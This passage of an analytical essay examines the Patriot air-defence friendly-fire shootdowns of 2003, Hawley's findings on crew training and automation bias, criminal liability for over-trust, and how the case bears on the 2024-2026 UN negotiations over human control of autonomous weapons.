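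The evidence on training is stronger. Besides DOT&E, the Army's own evaluation centre concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the training standard provided. Hawley also cites similar warnings about other Army units' digital command systems. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites an estimate that a novice in any complex activity needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time effort, to become an entry-level expert. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours. These numbers come from general research on expertise, so they are only a rough guide for Patriot crews.

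People improve most from practice when an expert supervises them and explains their mistakes, but much of the unit training that Hawley and colleagues had observed was closer to "free play". Army courses also tended to last a fixed time, whether or not everyone had reached the required standard.

Hawley criticized the Army for treating soldiers' performance in tests as a "supportability" issue, separate from the performance of the system. Testers therefore concentrated on hardware and software and thought that questionnaires were mostly enough to assess the operators. Hawley wanted them to verify soldiers' competence before a test and to gather evidence beyond soldiers' own opinions. In 1990, he had contributed to a review that found that inadequate preparation of soldiers was one of the most frequent reasons for failed tests.

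### Who had to answer for a fault

The last lesson draws on a remark credited to General Eric Shinseki, a former Army chief of staff, that a lesson is not learned until something changes. Hawley found a reason why so little had changed. If a test found an equipment fault, the programme manager had to produce a "get well" plan as a condition of release, and an independent evaluator monitored the plan's progress.

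The Training and Doctrine Command was responsible for training in the schools, and commands such as Forces Command were responsible for training in units. The evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a plan from them for correcting training faults. It could tell them about a problem, but they did not have to acknowledge it or propose a fix.

Calling human errors "training issues" was therefore more harmful than it sounds, because it moved a problem from a process that required a response to one that didn't. Even if a MANPRINT reviewer had correctly diagnosed the loss of human control, the Army could have filed the finding under training and released the system anyway. This is arguably the report's best explanation of why the warnings had so little effect, because it doesn't depend on anyone being careless or overconfident.

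Hawley places problems like this on a five-step ladder, which he adapted from the engineer Kim Vicente. The Patriot examples below illustrate each step.

| Step | What it covers | Patriot example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Size, shape, location, colour | The position of a switch |
| Cognitive | Information, cause and effect | Understanding why the system classified a track as a missile |
| Crew or team | Authority, communication, roles | Who may order a launch |
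| Organisational | Culture, rewards, structure, staffing | Teaching crews to trust the system without question |
| Political | Policy, budgets, regulations | No duty to produce a plan for training faults |

Problems become harder to solve towards the top, where Hawley rates them "Very Hard/Impossible". Traditional MANPRINT reviews dealt mostly with those near the bottom. Hawley's team could design better training, but organisational culture, budgets and regulations hindered its adoption. Human-factors specialists could warn decision makers about these obstacles but could not remove them.

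### What changed after 2003

The clearest change to the equipment was Weapon Safe, which Hawley described in Armed Forces Journal. It replaced the improvised practice of leaving launchers on standby and required operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, returning a launcher to ready was enough to fire it, so Weapon Safe would have given the crew another chance to stop. It would probably have helped less in the Tornado case, because a crew that trusted the missile symbol on its display would have consented.

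By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had also added more oversight of engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews to query the system about how it had classified and identified a track. Perhaps most important, in his view, the Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right. But it had not substantially lengthened training, and soldiers still left their posts before becoming truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not go as planned.

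Hawley's team had tried to go further in a demonstration with the Air Defense School. They combined simulators, prototype lessons and expert instructors in a course built on closely supervised practice, and tested it with soldiers from an operational unit. The team reported positive results, and units could then get the extra training equipment. But the Army did little to adopt the new teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

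Later tests support Hawley's assessment. After the test of the next build, PDB-6.5, DOT&E found that Patriot's complexity had exceeded operators' capabilities and training. The Army tested PDB-7 between May 2012 and January 2013, and DOT&E again judged training inadequate for complex engagements. The Army had transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy. This fits Hawley's complaint about turnover, but suggests that crews on deployment were more capable than those in the test. Ten years after the Tornado shootdown, DOT&E was still asking for a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target.

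DOT&E repeated its finding about training in its 2015 report. DOT&E also lists a December 2023 report on a user test of a newer build, PDB-8.1. The PDB-7 finding is now too old to show how well the Army trains its current crews.

Some of the wider testing problems have persisted. In *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a GAO official called them "long-standing". Testers also still rely heavily on surveys. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E describes surveys as often the only way to evaluate usability, workload, fatigue and frustration, and promises to design them better. Surveys are a reasonable way to measure frustration, but they cannot show whether a crew will catch a false missile track.

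The Army has meanwhile developed the Integrated Battle Command System. According to DOT&E, it connects Patriot radars and launchers, Sentinel surveillance radars and engagement operations centres through a single network. The U.S. Army reported that soldiers used it in a flight test on 2 October 2025 to destroy two manoeuvring cruise missiles, each with the first interceptor fired at it. A battery on this network should be less isolated than the one that shot down the Tornado, and other types of radar might reveal an error that Patriot radars share. But hitting two missiles is little evidence that a crew would recognise a friendly aircraft the system had misclassified. These benefits also depend on the network staying connected, and lost connections were among the problems in the 2006 test.

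A later Navy shootdown suggests that a larger team with more data may still not prevent friendly fire. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg had the type of combat information centre that the Army had looked to as a model for Patriot. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea, mistaking the jet for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, criticised a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the carrier's strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser.

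## The Patriot case in the debate on autonomous weapons

In his 2007 report, Hawley discusses how the Army develops and tests weapons, but not what the law should require of them. His findings reached the debate on autonomous weapons mainly through *Patriot Wars*, which he published ten years later in a think-tank series on the ethics of those weapons. Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface, had played a leading role in setting Pentagon policy on autonomous systems. In the endnotes, Hawley cites the project's 2005 technical report and two later publications on automation, but not the 2007 report.

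### Control and judgement

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. Roughly, it requires a person to understand the weapon and the situation well enough to judge an attack, and to be able to intervene. According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence systems, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013. Campaigners want a treaty that bans weapons falling short of the standard, but the term has no agreed definition. In its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), Article 36 also expressed concern about systems that need only nominal human input.

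The US government prefers the term "judgement". The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions require weapons designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could arguably satisfy this requirement by deciding carefully when and where to switch a weapon on, without controlling each shot. The word "appropriate" also lets the Pentagon decide how much judgement a given weapon needs.

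In the JURIST commentary *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the legal scholar Elliot Winter quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Patriot in automatic mode fits this definition. But the Pentagon's 2023 directive exempts some supervised systems, including those that defend manned bases against mass missile attacks, from an extra review by senior officials.

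### The person at the console

Hawley wrote in 2017 that US air defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how developers built the systems or how units used them. Officials confidently said they met it, even if that meant little more than "having a warm body" at the console. He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

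The remark applies to both firing modes, since a crew in semi-automatic mode that approves every recommendation has no more influence than a crew in automatic mode that never vetoes one. It fits the F/A-18 case less well. By Hawley's account, the tactical director's order to ready the launchers set off the launch, so the director had plenty of influence but did not realise what the order would do.

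The statute on human control that Hawley quotes does not seem to cover Patriot. It bars federal agencies from developing *strategic* defences that could fire on ballistic missiles in the "boost or post-boost phase" without a human decision, whereas Patriot intercepts short-range missiles much later in their flight. The statute therefore does not show that the United States had already tried a legal duty of human control and that it had failed. The requirement Hawley saw fail was vague, and the people subject to it interpreted it for themselves.

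Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and looked closely at Patriot and at the systems that shot down airliners over the Persian Gulf in 1988, Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. They argue that the shift from active control to passive supervision left operators with roles that were "minimal but impossibly complex".

Bode and Watts think that decades of this practice have created a norm, a shared understanding of what is appropriate. At least 89 militaries use air defence systems, and governments have generally treated them as unproblematic because the systems operate under strict limits. The norm emerged without any government having to declare that a minimal human role was good enough. Bode and Watts worry that it will undercut the effort to write a more demanding standard into law.

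Hawley's "warm body" remark is good evidence of such a norm in US air defence. Showing that 89 militaries share the norm is much harder, because an unspoken norm leaves little written evidence, and some governments may regard missile defence as a special case. The four disasters also cannot show how often supervision fails, because they exclude the cases in which an operator caught an error and held fire.

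### Over-trust and criminal guilt

In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Coco (2023) asks whether a court could have convicted the Patriot crew of a war crime if the Tornado had been a civilian airliner. Coco cites Hawley's 2017 paper but not the 2007 report. A conviction usually requires a guilty state of mind, called the mental element, as well as a prohibited act. Operators may lack that state of mind if they believe the machine.

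The answer depends on which mental element the law requires.

| Mental element | What a prosecutor must show | Likely effect of over-trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge | The operator knew the target was civilian and meant to attack it | Prevents conviction |
| Recklessness | The operator saw that the target might be civilian and accepted the risk | Prevents conviction if the operator never saw the risk |
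| Negligence | The operator took an unjustifiable risk that a reasonable person would have avoided | May not prevent conviction |
| None (strict liability) | The operator carried out the prohibited act | None |

The International Criminal Court generally applies the first standard. Under its rules, an honest mistake about the facts can clear a defendant even if it was unreasonable. One scholar has proposed treating "wilful blindness" to warning signs as knowledge, but Coco points out that the defendant might still not have intended to attack civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, and national laws could go further and punish negligence.

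Over-trust in machines makes little difference to the first row of the table, because an honest belief that an airliner is a missile has the same effect whether it comes from a computer or a frightened lookout. Over-trust matters more for recklessness, since it can stop an operator from noticing a risk that a more sceptical person would have seen.

Coco suggests that lawmakers consider negligence or strict liability for crimes committed with autonomous weapons, perhaps with lower sentences. Some studies found that people over-trust machines less when they are accountable for their decisions, though Coco notes that other researchers dispute this. The Patriot case shows a difficulty with the proposal. A court would judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances. The Patriot crew had learned to trust the system and knew of no fault in it, so they might well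 be acquitted of negligence, while strict liability would punish them for the Army's failure to tell them about the system's faults.

It would be hard to convict the operators' superiors instead. Commanders are normally responsible for crimes their subordinates commit, but there may be no crime if the operators lacked the required mental element. The testers and trainers who knew more than the crew had not directed an attack.

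### Hawley's conditions for prudent use

Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive at once. Operators who insisted on checking each missile could be overwhelmed, so trusting the system too little would be as dangerous in such an attack as trusting it too much was in 2003.

For less extreme situations he asks for "prudent use", which has three conditions:

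- Users accept that the system can be wrong. They build up trust through experience, and learn in which situations it deserves trust and in which it needs a closer look.
- Crews have a high level of expertise, which they gain from hands-on practice with "tough cases" and not from drills.
- Developers revise requirements and designs as they learn how people use the system, instead of leaving most of the evaluation to formal tests near the end.

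These conditions are hard to reconcile with Hawley's view, in the same paper, that it is unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of such a system. He probably means that prudent use lowers the risk without removing it. He makes a similar point when he calls the shootdowns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen in some complex systems. He places current automation on a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation.

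Hawley thinks some organisations manage comparable dangers well, such as air traffic control centres and the crews of nuclear submarines. Their staff stay wary even when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. In 2017 he did not count Patriot units among these organisations, and he warned that groups that work this way are often at odds with their parent organisation.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), puts more weight on design. ARI calls brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and proposes that the military certify systems before awarding a contract. This fits the Patriot case in one respect, since the crew could not have repaired the classification software. But Hawley thinks that human-factors specialists are better at finding such problems once a prototype exists, and that much of the work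 is trial and error with expert users. Certifying a system before users can try a realistic version could therefore miss the most important problems.

### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's ship-based air defence system. For Patriot, it cites Hawley's 2017 paper and a 2006 Army report by Hawley and Mares, but not the 2007 report. The comparison is useful because the two systems have similar capabilities. Both can identify a track and fire on it without human input, and both let a person halt the engagement.

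The Army and Navy used Patriot and Aegis differently. A 2002 Army manual made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual also warned that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might not be working properly.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army leaned towards the machine and the Navy towards the human. They add that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. That would support the view that the Patriot crew approved the shot at the Tornado, but Kahn and colleagues do not say which incidents they mean or give a source for this claim. They also misquote Hawley's "de facto" remark, replacing "an automated system" with "a semi-automatic system".

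The Navy's approach did not prevent disaster either. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military one. If the crew had trusted the system, they might not have shot down the airliner, although Kahn and colleagues note that researchers also blamed the design of the display.

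The Army and Navy approaches also differ less than the comparison suggests. The same Navy manual told crews to direct as many air units as possible to an unidentified contact, but required them to assume it was an enemy if time was short and no correct IFF reply came. A Navy crew following these instructions might have fired on the Tornado too. Weeks after the comparison came out, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18. None of this shows which approach is safer, because that would require knowing how often each system faced friendly or civilian aircraft and in what conditions.

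### Would a legal duty help?

A law could require only that a person be present with the power to approve or stop an attack. Patriot met that standard in 2003 in either firing mode, and its crews still shot down two friendly aircraft. The shootdowns are evidence against relying on human control defined this way.

Bode and Watts want the law to require that operators understand how the system makes targeting decisions, including known weaknesses such as problems with track classification. Operators must also have a sufficient grasp of the situation and be able to scrutinise the system's output. The crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these requirements. Nobody had told them about the classification fault, their battery had poor communications, and the Army had trained them to trust the system.

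A demanding duty would therefore have ruled out something that happened, and some of it would be practical to enforce. An inspector can check whether the crews' training covered a fault that testers had found, although it is much harder to check whether a tired crew will doubt a missile symbol when they have a minute to decide.

Hawley differs from Bode and Watts mainly over what to do when people cannot meet the standard. Bode and Watts treat their conditions as "hard boundaries" for autonomous weapons and warn that training is no panacea. Strictly applied, these conditions could rule out the fast automatic engagements that Hawley considers necessary against a mass missile attack. Hawley would keep automatic engagement for such attacks and rely on prudence elsewhere.

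The events of 2003 suggest a compromise, in which a duty would govern when commanders may switch to automatic mode. The Army was using a largely automatic protocol, which suits heavy missile attacks, under a sky full of friendly aircraft. Commanders can make that decision in advance, with time to think and a view of the wider air picture, so less would depend on an operator in the last minute. The duty would not have helped much if the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was already in semi-automatic mode, which is one reason the uncertainty about the firing mode matters.

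The Patriot case's relevance to newer weapons is open to dispute. Patriot applied classification rules that engineers had written, whereas a machine-learning system derives its own from data. Such a system might be less brittle, in which case the Patriot record would exaggerate its error rate. But Hawley's account of the operator does not depend on how the software works. People tend to trust any system that is nearly always right, and they have trouble checking it quickly. Coco describes a worse version of the problem, "deep automation bias", in which the machine's reasoning is so complex that people effectively cannot contest it. With Patriot, engineers could at least read the criteria and see that they were too broad.

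Patriot defends against missiles and aircraft, so the speed of the threat limits how long its crew has to decide, and a crew that waits may die. An army attacking a vehicle or a building can often take longer, so requiring human scrutiny would hinder it less. This makes Patriot a poor guide to how well people would supervise slower attacks. On the other hand, a machine may misidentify people on the ground more often, because a civilian cannot carry an identifying transponder as a friendly aircraft can.

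A further objection is that people make mistakes without automation, as the Vincennes crew did with a correct display in front of them. Coco cites experiments in which people with a working automated aid did better than people without one, but did worse when the aid was wrong. Whether the aid is worth having then depends on how often it fails. Let *u* be the error rate of people working alone, *a* their error rate when the aid is right, *b* their error rate when it is wrong, and *q* the share of cases in which it is wrong. The aid reduces errors overall if

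(1 − *q*)*a* + *qb* < *u*, which means *q* < (*u* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

Suppose people err in 5 per cent of cases when working alone, 1 per cent with a correct aid and 60 per cent with a wrong one. The aid then reduces errors overall as long as it is wrong in fewer than about 7 per cent of cases. These numbers are invented, and the public accounts of Patriot do not give real ones. Without such rates, two fatal errors cannot settle whether automation made the force more dangerous. Training a crew to catch more of the machine's mistakes lowers its error rate when the aid is wrong, so the crew can safely use a less reliable system.

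### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The Patriot case is a good test of the wording used in these talks, though there is no reason to think the wording came from Hawley's 2017 paper, which appeared after the talks began.

From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. In its 18 December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Patriot in automatic mode seems to fit this description too.

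The main argument was over the word "control". Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the United States refused the term "human control" at the March session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Stop Killer Robots replied in effect, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), that there can be no meaningful accountability without meaningful human control. The campaign counted users' functional understanding of a weapon as a key part of that control, and such understanding is also the first of Bode and Watts's conditions.

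In April the chair wrote that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was necessary for autonomous weapons to comply with international law. According to JURIST, he listed measures by which states should secure it:

- a responsible chain of command;
- effects that people can adequately anticipate and control;
- mission parameters that the system cannot significantly change;
- the ability to deactivate the system in time;
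- a defined area of operation.

Patriot in 2003 would probably have met most of these requirements. It had a chain of command, software that did not rewrite its own mission, a limited range and a crew who could stop it. Its classification faults would clearly have raised a question only under the requirement to anticipate effects. Winter argues that the list doesn't adequately cover an operator's ability to intervene, but the Patriot crews had that ability and lacked a reason to think they should use it.

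The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, records in den Bosch calling the agreed elements "a monumental result". The elements included a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This addresses the problem with Patriot more directly than the April list did. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed.

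The final wording was "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to attach "human" to both nouns, since "control" alone might not have to be human. Greece also preferred the earlier wording, according to a United Nations transcript, but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey said, according to another transcript, that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. A state could then decide that a barely trained operator with a veto was enough, the outcome Bode and Watts feared.

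The convention's review conference had to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on a rulebook. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, and on 21 November the conference agreed only to continue the talks for two more years, aiming to develop new rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that governments would "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding.
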